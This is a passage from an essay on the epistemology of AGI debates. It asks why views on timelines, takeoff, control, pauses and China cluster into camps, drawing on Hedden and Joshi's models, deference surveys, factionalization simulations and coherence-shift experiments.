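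Joshi therefore concedes that if one principle underlies everything the two sides dispute, the clustering of their views creates no problem beyond the ordinary worries about disagreement and about where people get their beliefs. But if five separate principles underlie nine disputes, a partisan has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

### Could one side be wrong about everything?

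Joshi considers several reasons why one side might be wrong more often than chance across the disputed questions. Lower intelligence wouldn't explain this, since it would lead to guessing. A general distrust of experts might, but each side distrusts some experts and accepts others. Confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes) would be a plausible explanation if one side had much more of it, but studies find about the same amount on both sides.

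Another possibility is that people differ in how strongly they respond to threats. Some psychologists have found that conservatives respond more strongly on average. Even if that is right, it doesn't show who is mistaken, because the appropriate level of alarm depends on how dangerous the world is. Similarly, a difference in temperament might well affect people's views on control, a pause and China together, but nobody could say which temperament produced the mistaken views without first knowing how dangerous AI is.

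Joshi thinks the most promising explanation is that the two sides have different moral instincts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could be wrong wherever the sides disagree if those three extra instincts are misleading, and liberals could be if the instincts are a guide to moral truth. Joshi doubts that the research establishes this difference, because Haidt's questionnaire may measure only the conservative versions of these instincts. It asks about chastity, for instance, but liberals may feel something similar about the environment.

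The more often partisans think their side is right, the more they should moderate. Someone who thinks their side is right on about 60 percent of disputed yes-or-no questions has to think the other side is right on about 40 percent, which is only slightly worse than guessing. If they raise their own side's figure to about 95 percent, the other side's falls to about 5 percent, which is much harder to explain.

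Moderating can mean becoming less confident or adopting some of the other side's views. The sensible way to do it is to seek out the evidence the other side has seen and change one's beliefs if it is persuasive. Joshi doesn't recommend picking four or five beliefs and switching them, which would be arbitrary. Seeking out the other side's evidence won't always be straightforward when opponents don't do the same. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, argues that there are elegant rules for adjusting one's confidence when others disagree, but none for dealing with people who refuse to moderate how they gather evidence.

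### Hedden's reply

Hedden argues that one side could be right about everything without the other being anti-reliable. Liberals and conservatives agree on an enormous number of questions. Both think, for example, that slavery should be illegal and that the United States shouldn't launch a surprise nuclear attack on Britain. People don't think of these as political issues because the two sides agree. Suppose the sides agree on 91 of 100 questions and are right about all 91. A side that is wrong about the other nine is still right 91 percent of the time.

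This is a fair point, and it applies to AGI as well, since the camps agree about much of what AI can do today. But it doesn't remove the puzzle. Joshi sometimes limits the claim to disputed questions, and Hedden accepts that something still has to explain why a second cluster exists, when people's errors might have been scattered at random. Hedden suggests that the second cluster's members are following an opinion leader.

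To show how this could happen, Hedden adapts a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. In Hedden's model, independent thinkers answer a series of orthogonal questions, and each has the same chance, *p*, of getting any question right, with *p* above 0.5. Some of these thinkers are chosen at random as opinion leaders, so the leaders are no more likely to be right than anyone else. People who don't think independently each pick a leader at random and copy all of that leader's answers.

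The chance that an independent thinker gives a particular series of *n* answers, *m* of them correct, is *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*). Since *p* is larger than 1 − *p*, each additional correct answer makes a series more likely. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 independent thinkers who answer ten questions and have a 0.6 chance of being right about each.

| Answers | Possible patterns | People giving each pattern | Total people |
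|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 1 | 605 | 605 |
| One wrong | 10 | 403 | 4,031 |
| Two wrong | 45 | 269 | 12,093 |
| All ten wrong | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Hardly anyone gets every answer right, but the fully correct set of answers is more common than any other set. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth. Hedden infers that if there are two clusters, one consists of independent thinkers and the other of somebody's followers. Any individual's chance of being right about all ten questions is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. But the chance is about 0.5 for someone at the core of one of two clusters, who gives exactly its most common answers. People who find themselves in a cluster should then be far *more* confident that they are right about everything.

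Hedden also finds that this person should become *less* confident in each disputed answer. The person was 60 percent confident in each one before learning about the clusters, but should be only about 50 percent confident afterwards, with no way to tell which cluster is which. Both results hold because the disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong. If the clusters dispute all ten questions, the person's expected score falls from six to five, while the chance of a perfect score rises from 0.6 percent to about 50 percent.

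So Hedden and Joshi disagree less than they seem to. Both would tell a partisan with no other evidence to be less confident in their answer to any single disputed question. But confidence in answers that both clusters share should rise to nearly 100 percent.

### Would the truth have a visible cluster?

The figure of 0.5 holds only if the truth cluster is one of the two that people have noticed. Suppose 10,000 followers join the 100,000 independent thinkers, half copying one leader and half copying another. Each leader's answers would then be shared by about 5,000 people, while only 605 people would be right about everything. The two largest clusters would therefore be the two groups of followers, whose members would have about a 0.6 percent chance of being right about everything, the same as their leaders.

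Hedden accepts that the truth cluster might not be large or prominent, but argues that being in a well-known cluster should still raise a person's confidence unless they already have reason to think that neither well-known cluster is the true one. The arithmetic provides such a reason when individuals are only a little better than chance. If each independent thinker were right 90 percent of the time, 35 percent of them would get all ten questions right and their cluster would be obvious, but that accuracy would be remarkable on the questions that divide the AGI camps.

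The model also assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, whether one independent thinker gets it right doesn't help predict whether the next one will. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, anything that affects several people's judgement at once can break this assumption, such as a misleading witness or an overheated courtroom. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) works out the consequences for shared evidence. Suppose a defendant is guilty, but the first ten jurors voted to acquit. An observer who knows both facts should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it above that.

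People who study AGI share much of their evidence, such as benchmark results and figures on computing power. Suppose that on each of ten questions, the shared evidence has an 80 percent chance of favouring the true answer, and each person has a 75 percent chance of interpreting it correctly. Each person is then right 65 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and independent thinkers will cluster around whatever the evidence favours. If each question has its own body of evidence, the evidence will favour the truth on all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). If there were two clusters and someone at the core of one couldn't tell which was which, their chance of being right about everything would be about 5 percent, instead of 50.

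Opinion leaders can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider a very large group in which everyone has the same chance, *r*, of following a single leader, and those who don't follow are right with probability *p*. They report that the majority stays reliable only if *r* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). When the leader is wrong, only people who ignore the leader can be right, so the share who are right is about (1 − *r*) × *p*, which must be more than half. When *p* is 65 percent, the limit is 23 percent, so if a quarter of the group follows a leader who is wrong, most of the group will be wrong.

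This doesn't refute Hedden's main point that clusters can form for innocent reasons and that one of them might be right. But it does mean that a member of an AGI camp can't use the figure of 0.5 without showing that independent thinkers formed one of the visible camps and that the evidence they shared was sound.

### Telling the clusters apart

Hedden suggests three kinds of evidence that might help people work out which cluster they are in. The most important is direct evidence about the disputed questions. Someone with strong evidence that AI can improve itself without more chips can reasonably be much more than 50 percent confident in a fast takeoff, whatever the other camp thinks. But members of both camps believe they have such evidence. If Joshi is right that each side has seen a skewed selection of the evidence, each side will find its own selection convincing.

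In Hedden's model, people who realise they copied an opinion leader know that they are in the follower cluster. If there are two clusters, they should then become nearly certain of the other cluster's answers. A student who remembers getting short AGI timelines from an essay would have to become nearly certain of long timelines, which is strange because the essay might be right. This result depends on assuming that one of the two clusters must be true. Without that assumption, the student has learned only that their agreement with the essay isn't independent support for the essay's view.

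People may not be able to tell reliably by introspection what shaped their views. Joshi cites an experiment by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's views of a policy depended almost entirely on which party supported it. The participants denied that this had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people.

The last kind of evidence is a cluster's shape. Independent thinkers should form something like a cone, with the most people at the exact centre and slightly fewer at each nearby set of answers. Followers who copy everything should form a cylinder, with many people giving identical answers and few giving similar ones. Hedden offers this only as a proof of concept, and notes that followers who copy each answer with some probability will also form a cone.

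Existing data couldn't show such a shape for AGI in any case. Field's survey of machine-learning researchers had nine statements and 111 respondents. Simple yes-or-no answers would have allowed 512 possible patterns, more than four for each respondent. The survey offered five possible answers to each statement, which allowed nearly two million patterns.

Beliefs may also cluster tightly just because one of them is unpopular. *Identifying bias*, a forum post, argues that people whose factual beliefs all happen to suit their values have probably formed them in a biased way, especially if the beliefs are unrelated. One commenter replied that even correct ideas come bundled with others when few people hold them. When nearly everyone was religious, for example, the few atheists tended to hold many other radical views, because only unusually radical people were willing to be atheists. If this is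 right, the agreement among early believers in short timelines about many other things is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

Hedden's rule is also hard to apply to AGI because there are more than two camps. Hedden thinks that people who have no way to tell the camps apart should match their confidence in an answer to the share of camps that give it. Suppose someone counts *AI 2027* as one camp, Narayanan and Kapoor as another, and the circle around Epoch as a third. Two of the three have long timelines, so this person should be about 67 percent confident in long timelines. Counting the last two as one camp would lower that to 50 percent, and so would keeping all three and adding a fourth for the AI developers who expect AGI soon and expect it to go well. How an observer divides people into camps shouldn't affect the estimate of when AGI is likely to arrive.

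### The odds for an AGI package

Suppose a package of beliefs about AGI contains ten conclusions, each with a 65 percent chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.65^10, or about 1.3 percent. Someone who accepts all ten at that level of confidence should then be almost certain that at least one is wrong.

The chance of being right on all ten questions is much higher if the conclusions depend on a single model. In the earlier example, Ana gave her model a 60 percent chance of being right, and gave each conclusion a 95 percent chance if the model is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. Each conclusion still has a 65 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 × 0.95^10 + 0.4 × 0.2^10, or about 36 percent.

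| | Independent conclusions | Conclusions that depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or ten right | 9% | 55% |
| Four to eight right | 89% | 10% |
| Three or fewer right | 3% | 35% |
| Average number right | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The shared model makes complete success far more likely, but it also makes near-total failure more likely. If the model is wrong, about eight of the ten conclusions will be wrong. A person who accepted all ten would then be anti-reliable for the same reason as the spaceship engineer, and we wouldn't need to suppose that they were drawn towards falsity. If the conclusions were independent, getting three or fewer right would be very unusual.

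Because the ten conclusions depend on one model, evidence against one is also evidence against the others. If one proved false, confidence in the model should fall from 60 percent to about 9 percent, and confidence in each of the other nine conclusions from 65 percent to about 26 percent. If the conclusions were independent, confidence in the other nine would stay at 65 percent.

The chance that the whole package is right can hardly exceed the chance that the model is right, even if the conclusions follow closely from the model. Someone who is 60 percent confident in the model can't reasonably be 80 percent confident that all its conclusions are right. Dietrich and List found the same kind of limit for juries, where the quality of the shared evidence limits how reliable the group can be.

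No AGI package depends entirely on one model. Suppose five of the ten conclusions depend on the model and the other five are independent of it and of one another. The chance that all ten are right is then only about 5 percent (0.464 × 0.65^5). Someone who accepts every position in a camp's package would therefore very likely be wrong about something, even if the camp had a good model of AI progress.

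Joshi's argument is therefore much weaker against the beliefs in the package that depend on one model. Someone can think the other camp is wrong about both timelines and takeoff because it made one mistake about how AI advances. But that mistake doesn't explain why the other camp would also be wrong about China and AI rights, so Joshi's challenge applies in full to anyone who thinks it is wrong about those too.

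### Does the other camp count as a peer?

Joshi treats clustering as a separate problem from disagreement between two equally good judges, and uses an account by the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) to explain why. Roughly, a person's epistemic peer on a question is someone they would expect, setting aside their own reasoning about it, to be as likely as they are to get it right. Elga defends the "equal weight view", on which someone who finds that a peer disagrees should think both are equally likely to be right.

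To see the appeal of this view, imagine two forecasters, Ines and Karl, who consider themselves equally good. They disagree about ten questions, and each time Ines is 70 percent confident that Karl made the mistake. She would then expect to be right about seven of the ten. From this she could conclude that she is the better forecaster before any question had been settled, even though the disagreements alone can't show that.

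Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly every controversial belief, even though intelligent people disagree about so much, because controversial questions are connected. Suppose Ines expects a fast takeoff and Karl a slow one. Even if Ines ignores her own reasoning about takeoff, she still thinks Karl is wrong about whether current methods can lead to AGI and whether AI can automate research. People who are wrong about those questions are less likely to be right about takeoff. So Ines doesn't consider Karl a peer on takeoff, however clever and well informed he is, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to drop to 50 percent confidence.

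This seems too easy, because Ines is relying on other views that Karl also disputes. Perhaps she should treat all the disputed questions as one and ask whether Karl is her peer on that combined question. Elga replies that if the disagreement goes deep enough, there is no definite answer to whether Karl is her peer. Once Ines sets aside everything she believes about AI progress, she has too little left to judge whether Karl is good at thinking about it, so the equal weight view doesn't settle what she should do. But Elga accepts that two people who share enough common ground to judge each other's abilities should give each other's views considerable weight.

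Many disagreements about AGI are probably of this shallower kind. Kokotajlo and Erdil could trace theirs to two questions and agreed about much else. Forecasters in different camps also accept many of the same facts about today's systems, and they can compare how well each of them predicted those facts. The political opponents in Elga's example may have no such way to assess one another. Having one makes it harder for forecasters to dismiss the other camp.

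A tangle also protects only the beliefs that are part of it. If Ines thinks that timelines have no bearing on whether AI systems deserve rights, Karl's mistakes about timelines give her no reason to discount his opinion about rights. If she treats the package as one connected outlook, a serious error could undermine most of it. If she treats its parts as separate, she has to consider for each one whether Karl might be right.

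## How much of a camp's agreement comes from shared sources?

Few people have time to work out every question in an AGI package themselves, so they defer, believing some things because someone else does. A reader who finds an author convincing about timelines has some reason to trust the same author about takeoff, and may adopt the author's views on control and China as well. If thousands of readers do this with two authors who disagree, two camps appear, as with Hedden's opinion leaders. This can happen even if each author's answers to the different questions are unrelated.

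A forum post, *The problem of graceful deference*, gives an example from AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to warn that AGI could destroy humanity, and many who accepted the warning also accepted his priorities. The post argues that the field therefore put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Its writer used to give a technical explanation for choosing a research topic, and now regrets not saying first that they chose it mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it.

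### Ten followers of one forecaster

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2035, and ten people tell her that it will arrive by then. Each of them answers 70 percent of such questions correctly. If they all worked out their answers separately, each answer should multiply her odds by 7/3, and after ten she should be more than 99.9 percent confident. If nine of them copied the tenth, she has heard one opinion ten times and should be 70 percent confident.

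Suppose ten people each name a year for AGI, each forecast has a typical error of ten years, and Maya takes the average. How much averaging reduces the error depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. The ten forecasts are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, which is ten when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. Most real cases fall somewhere in between.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Worth how many independent forecasts? |
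|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 years | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 years | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 |

Adding more people barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth about two independent ones.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people who worry about AI were treating one another's timelines as independent when nearly everything they knew might come from the same ten or so people. Clarke feared that this would make them overconfident, and that those who talked to each other most would converge on similar dates for no good reason.

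One reader replied with a story from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI was about to reach a certain milestone, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. Some of those smart people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, so deferring had given these people a true belief, but their agreement was hardly better evidence than his word.

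People are not very good at spotting this kind of repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 132 people made-up social media posts about genetically modified crops. Everyone read one post on each side, then nine more in favour, in three batches. For some participants each post cited a different expert, and for others all the posts in favour cited the same one. The first batch raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising only among people who saw new experts. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where most of the posts opposed the crops.

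So people do eventually discount a repeated source, at least when every post names it. Someone who says "my median is 2032" usually doesn't name a source, which makes the repetition much harder to notice. This is why Clarke advised people to say whom they defer to and how, and to ask others how they reached their dates. A good answer might be "I thought about it for half an hour and put my own numbers into a published model" or "I trust one researcher who seems to have thought about it most." A commenter on *Broad Timelines* goes further and usually reports probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, so that other people don't count the same opinion twice.

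### Whom people said they followed in 2022

Clarke also ran a survey and analysed the results with a colleague, McCaffary. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that 91 users of two forums popular with people who worry about AI answered in October 2022. They named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which was a large funder of AI safety work. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions and grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together, so three of the five leading outside sources may have been closer to one.

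Even the other two may not have been fully independent. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's forecasting model and allegedly said that *AI 2027* was based on it, though with his own estimates of how much computing power AGI would need. If so, the same model helped produce both a late date and an early one, so people can share a source's method and still disagree about the answer.

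There are several reasons not to treat the many survey respondents who named themselves as evidence against the shared-source explanation. Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke suspected that people with their own views were keener to take it, because having your own views is "cool". Another forum user thought that some respondents might not admit even to themselves that they had no independent view. There is also no agreed point at which studying someone's argument makes their view your own. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post argued that people who hear "AGI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out opposing reasons.

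Clarke replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing isn't deference, a distinction that helps explain packages. If a reader checks Cotra's model and accepts it, the model is a common cause of the reader's beliefs in the sense discussed earlier, even though it came from someone else. If the reader takes only the date from it, the explanation is a shared source. We can't tell from the survey which readers did which.

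The survey is also four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. It came before *AI 2027*, and the forecast that made Cotra so influential has since aged badly. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when that much would become available, and put AGI in the 2050s. (By 2022 Cotra had moved the date to about 2040.) In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) thinks that most of the model has held up well. The main mistake was the rate at which better algorithms make computing power go further, which Cotra estimated at about 30 percent a year when the true figure was about 200 percent. Cotra had said that this part of the model had received the least research.

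Because of this and some smaller errors, the model used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for the effective computing power available to AI, when the actual rate was 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. An updated version of the model with corrected figures gives a date of 2030. Everyone who relied on Cotra's date had also relied on this mistake, so asking more of them would not have revealed it.

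*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* points out another drawback of borrowing only a date, which is that people who defer blindly can't update. When better figures on algorithms came out, readers who knew Cotra's date but didn't understand the model behind it couldn't revise the date themselves and had to wait for Cotra to do it.

### Packages without a leader

A group's beliefs can also form packages when nobody copies anyone else. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) built a computer model of people who want the truth and share their evidence honestly. Each simulated person faces two unrelated problems with two options each. Everyone knows that one option works half the time. The other works slightly more often, but people don't know whether it is better or worse. In every round, they try whichever option they think is better and tell everyone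 the result. If they all took each other's results at face value, they would end up agreeing.

In this model, though, they trust a result less if it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from theirs on *either* problem. After hearing a report of some evidence E, a person's confidence that E really happened is

P_new(E) = max(1 − d × m × (1 − P_old(E)), 0)

where P_old(E) is how likely the person thought E was beforehand, d is the distance between the two people's beliefs, and m is how quickly distrust grows with distance. Suppose m is 1 and the listener thought the evidence was 75 percent likely. A report from someone with identical beliefs raises this to 100 percent. If the speaker agrees about one problem but takes the opposite extreme on the other, d is 1 and the listener stays at 75 percent, so the report has no effect. If they are at opposite extremes on both, d is about 1.41 and confidence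 *falls* to about 65 percent.

Disagreement about the first problem can therefore stop people from learning from each other about the second. Weatherall and O'Connor ran simulations in which the group had already split over the first problem. When it also split over the second, the two divisions lined up more closely than they would have if people had decided whom to trust separately for each problem. More distrust also generally meant fewer true beliefs, because people who had wrongly rejected the better option stopped trying it and ignored those who still did.

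In the previous section, Ines could reasonably discount Karl's opinion about takeoff because she thought he was wrong about related questions. The simulated people discount opinions in this way even when the questions are unrelated. An engineer who finds the dates in *AI 2027* absurd might likewise ignore its writers' evidence about how today's AI systems misbehave, though that evidence could be sound even if the dates are wrong.

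Weatherall and O'Connor present this as only one way packages could arise, and don't deny that common causes produce some of them. But they needed worryingly few assumptions to produce packages this way. Trusting people who have been right before is sensible, and anyone who trusts their own judgement will think that the people who agree with them have been right more often.

Distrust can also shape a package more directly. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously may become more confident that AGI is near, so his opinion still decides theirs. One reader of Clarke's post called this "anti-deference".

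### The parallel-groups experiment

If belief packages spread from a few early participants in the AGI debate, different early participants might have produced different packages. We can't rerun the debate to find out, but *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on American politics.

The researchers recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two online experiments, and in each one divided the participants at random into ten groups that didn't know about one another. Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 statements about subjects such as robot lawyers, petrol engines and teaching the great books. In eight groups, they first saw which party's members had been more likely to agree so far, and in the other two they didn't. The researchers had picked issues on which few people already had an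 opinion or knew a party line.

In the first experiment, seeing the parties' positions more than doubled the average gap in agreement between the parties, from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one group was less likely to agree in another. The first ten people to answer made a large difference. Their party split on an issue had a correlation of 0.67 with the split among everyone who came later, while the split in the groups that saw no party information had a correlation of only 0.18 with the final result.

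The packages also varied from group to group. In two groups, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, while in another group they were more likely to think so. On average, how strongly pairs of opinions went together in one group explained only 3 percent of the variation in another. Someone who saw just one group could probably have invented a philosophy to explain its package, even though the package had come about by chance.

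The second experiment is a reason to be cautious about applying this to AGI. Participants first chose the most plausible explanation for their party's position and then predicted, for a chance to win $100, which party would agree more. Macy and colleagues expected this to make earlier answers more influential, but it made them less influential, apparently because people thought more about the statement itself. The first ten answers predicted the later party split less well (a correlation of 0.42) than the groups without party information did (0.69). Chance decides who takes which side when social influence is stronger than the issue's own appeal.

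People who study AGI have usually thought about takeoff for longer than these participants thought about robot lawyers. The experimenters also asked for opinions "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", and AGI camps have no labels that strong. Reasons also limit how much early voices can shape a camp's views. Early voices probably could not have created a large camp that thought AI research had reached a dead end and also expected AGI next year.

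Shared sources could more easily have settled a camp's views on topics that depend little on its model of AI progress, such as China or AI rights. They could have the most influence on new questions. When someone first proposes a particular treaty or a pause, hardly anyone has studied it, so the first well-known people to comment may set their camp's position.

### Is it reasonable to follow one's own side?

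Philosophers disagree about whether people who defer to their own political side are making a mistake. In *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, Van Doorn (2024) argues that people can defer in this way because they want the truth. A sensible listener asks whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and people on the listener's own side often look better on both counts. They are less likely to want to mislead the listener. They also share the listener's values, so they are more likely to recommend what the listener would choose with more time and knowledge on a question such as health policy.

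Van Doorn cites experiments that fit this account better than they fit blind loyalty. When supporters of Donald Trump and Joe Biden read a persuasive message about a policy, they moved towards it about as much when they were told that their own leader opposed it as when they were not. In another study, people moved towards positions taken by the other party's leader. People also rely on party cues mostly when they have no strong opinion of their own, which is when deferring makes most sense.

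In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard agrees that deferring would often be fine if people first had certain values and then looked for others who shared them. But Woodard thinks people usually become attached to a party first, often through family and friends, and the party then shapes their values. In one study Woodard cites, partisans often picked the policy their party endorsed even when another was clearly closer to their own stated values. Party labels made them more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose in line with those values.

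Woodard thinks it also matters why someone defers. Suppose James believes everything his parents say because he wants them to love him, and they happen to be right about everything. His beliefs are all true, but he doesn't hold them for a good reason. Someone who defers to a party out of loyalty is in the same position, however reliable the party is. Woodard also thinks Joshi's argument against partisans applies to anyone who defers to one side on everything.

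People can also trust political allies too much on subjects unrelated to politics. Woodard describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which participants sorted made-up shapes called "blaps". They could see how accurate each adviser had been, but they still preferred advice from people who shared their politics over advice from people who were better at the task. Van Doorn replies that participants may have thought like-minded people were less likely to deceive them. That might make the choice less tribal, but participants were still choosing worse advisers.

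For AGI, van Doorn's argument from shared values works best for questions such as whether to pause, where a reader may want advice from someone who weighs risks and benefits in a similar way. It gives little reason to trust a like-minded person about when AGI will arrive. A record of accurate forecasts is much more relevant to that question, but it is little reason to trust someone's view on whether AI systems can suffer. Suppose an author is right about 80 percent of disputed questions about AI progress and 55 percent of those about politics and ethics. A reader who takes the author's view on five of each should expect to get 6.75 of the ten right, but would expect eight if they assumed the author was as reliable on politics and ethics as on AI progress.

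So it is often reasonable to defer to others on one question, but rarely on a whole package. Woodard advises voters to hold fewer opinions, hold them less firmly, study the questions that matter most to them, and choose sources for the rest by something more specific than which side those sources are on, and this advice suits AGI too.

### People who already agreed

Members of a camp may agree because people who already held its views were more likely to join. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will be dangerous is more likely to take a job in AI safety, read its forums and make friends there. That person's agreement with their colleagues would look like the result of persuasion, even though the colleagues may have had no influence.

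Woodard quotes Levendusky's figures on what Americans did when their party and their view on an issue no longer matched. In 53 percent of cases they changed their view to fit the party, and in 28 percent they changed party to fit their view. So selection, here meaning a change of party, accounted for about a third of the cases in which people resolved the mismatch. There are no such figures for AGI camps, but selection may well matter more there, since people choose an employer or a forum as adults, while many inherit a party from their parents.

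Selection can produce a package even among people whose beliefs were unrelated. Say 500 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI soon, and half of them, like half of the other 500, think control will be very hard. The two beliefs are then independent, and 250 people hold each of the four combinations. People who hold both beliefs find a welcoming camp, and so do people who hold neither. The other 500 agree with each camp about only one thing, and half of them lose interest and stop posting. Among the 750 who remain, the correlation between the two beliefs is 0.33, though nobody has changed their mind or copied anyone. If nine in ten of the people with mixed views left, the correlation would be 0.82.

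Selection and deference can also work together. A student who concludes after careful thought that AGI is near might join a group that shares this view, then adopt the group's views on China and AI rights because its members seem to be right about timelines.

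## Do people adjust separate judgments to fit the side they favour?

The motivated-coherence explanation applies only when a person changes their answer to one question because of what it would mean for another, without new evidence about either. Someone who copies an author's views, or joins a camp that already shares their own, hasn't done this.

On other subjects, people seem to hold suspiciously convenient combinations of beliefs, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls "belief overkill". In one of his examples, people's views on the health risks of weapons testing went along with their views on its military advantages, although neither has any bearing on the other. In another, people who thought the death penalty was inherently immoral also thought it didn't deter crime, while those who thought it was a just punishment also thought it did. Someone could think that the death penalty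 is immoral and that it saves lives, but this is uncomfortable because it means admitting that abolition has a downside. Similarly, a supporter of an AI pause could think that it would delay valuable medicines by years, and an opponent could think that carrying on is very dangerous.

Two processes could produce such combinations. People may want a particular conclusion and reason their way towards it, or they may find it easier to think about a question when all the considerations support the same answer. The second process could affect someone who has no stake in the answer.

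### Wanting a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and accept it only if they find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memories for that justification in a biased way. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures, and not notice that they could have made the opposite case.

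People who can't find a decent justification for the conclusion they want often have to accept an unwelcome one. But for AGI timelines, a decent justification is probably easy to find. Someone who hopes AGI is far away can point to slow adoption and a long history of failed predictions, while someone who hopes it is near can point to rising benchmark scores. All of this is real evidence, so a person who remembers only the part that suits them can still sound reasonable.

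Wanting to be right helps in some cases. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they learned of this requirement before seeing the information. Forecasters who write for critical readers from the start might therefore benefit, while those who settle on a date privately and defend it later might not. People also need to know a better way to reason. In one study, participants who expected to justify their predictions about a person were *more* easily swayed by irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything they had been told.

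### A libel case with no right answer

The best-known evidence for the second process comes from a study using a fictional lawsuit. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked 54 students to act as judges. Quest, a struggling software company, was suing Jack Smith, a shareholder who had posted a warning about it on an online bulletin board. After the post, Quest's share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt.

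The two sides disagreed about six points:

- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the collapse
- what Smith's motive was
- whether he had broken a company rule
- whether the law should regulate speech online
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students answered questions that raised the same points about unrelated companies and people, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. The main analysis left out six students who changed sides partway through. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three quarters chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. In the table below, positive ratings favour Quest, and the average correlation is calculated from the published figures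 for each pair of points.

| | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Average rating by students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Average correlation between two points of dispute | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the cause of the collapse and the newspaper comparison | −0.30 | 0.53 |

Psychologists call this a coherence shift. As people start to favour a verdict, their assessments of separate pieces of evidence shift towards it, and so towards one another. In under an hour, the students' answers became about as correlated as Americans' views on the minimum wage and police bias were in the survey Joshi used.

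Part of the increase was reasonable. The earlier questions were about different people, so there was little reason for the answers to be linked, whereas in a single case one fact can bear on another. For example, if Smith's warning was well founded, bad management probably contributed more to the company's collapse. But the students' answers about whether the message caused the collapse also became strongly linked to their answers about whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, even though the first question has no bearing on the second.

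The shift also didn't depend on having to defend a verdict. Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to hold off deciding until another judge had ruled, and found that their ratings had moved by then. But these students had first stated a preliminary leaning, which might have committed them to a side. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) therefore asked some students for their ratings before asking which way they leaned. In two further experiments, they told students only to memorise or understand the case. Coherence shifts appeared in all three experiments, so people can apparently start to fit the evidence together when they are only trying to follow a complicated dispute.

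### How a small lean can grow

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift with a constraint-satisfaction model. Each claim is a point in a network, where it strengthens claims that support the same conclusion and weakens claims that support the opposite one. The network settles when one group of claims is clearly stronger than the other. Influence runs in both directions between the evidence and the conclusion.

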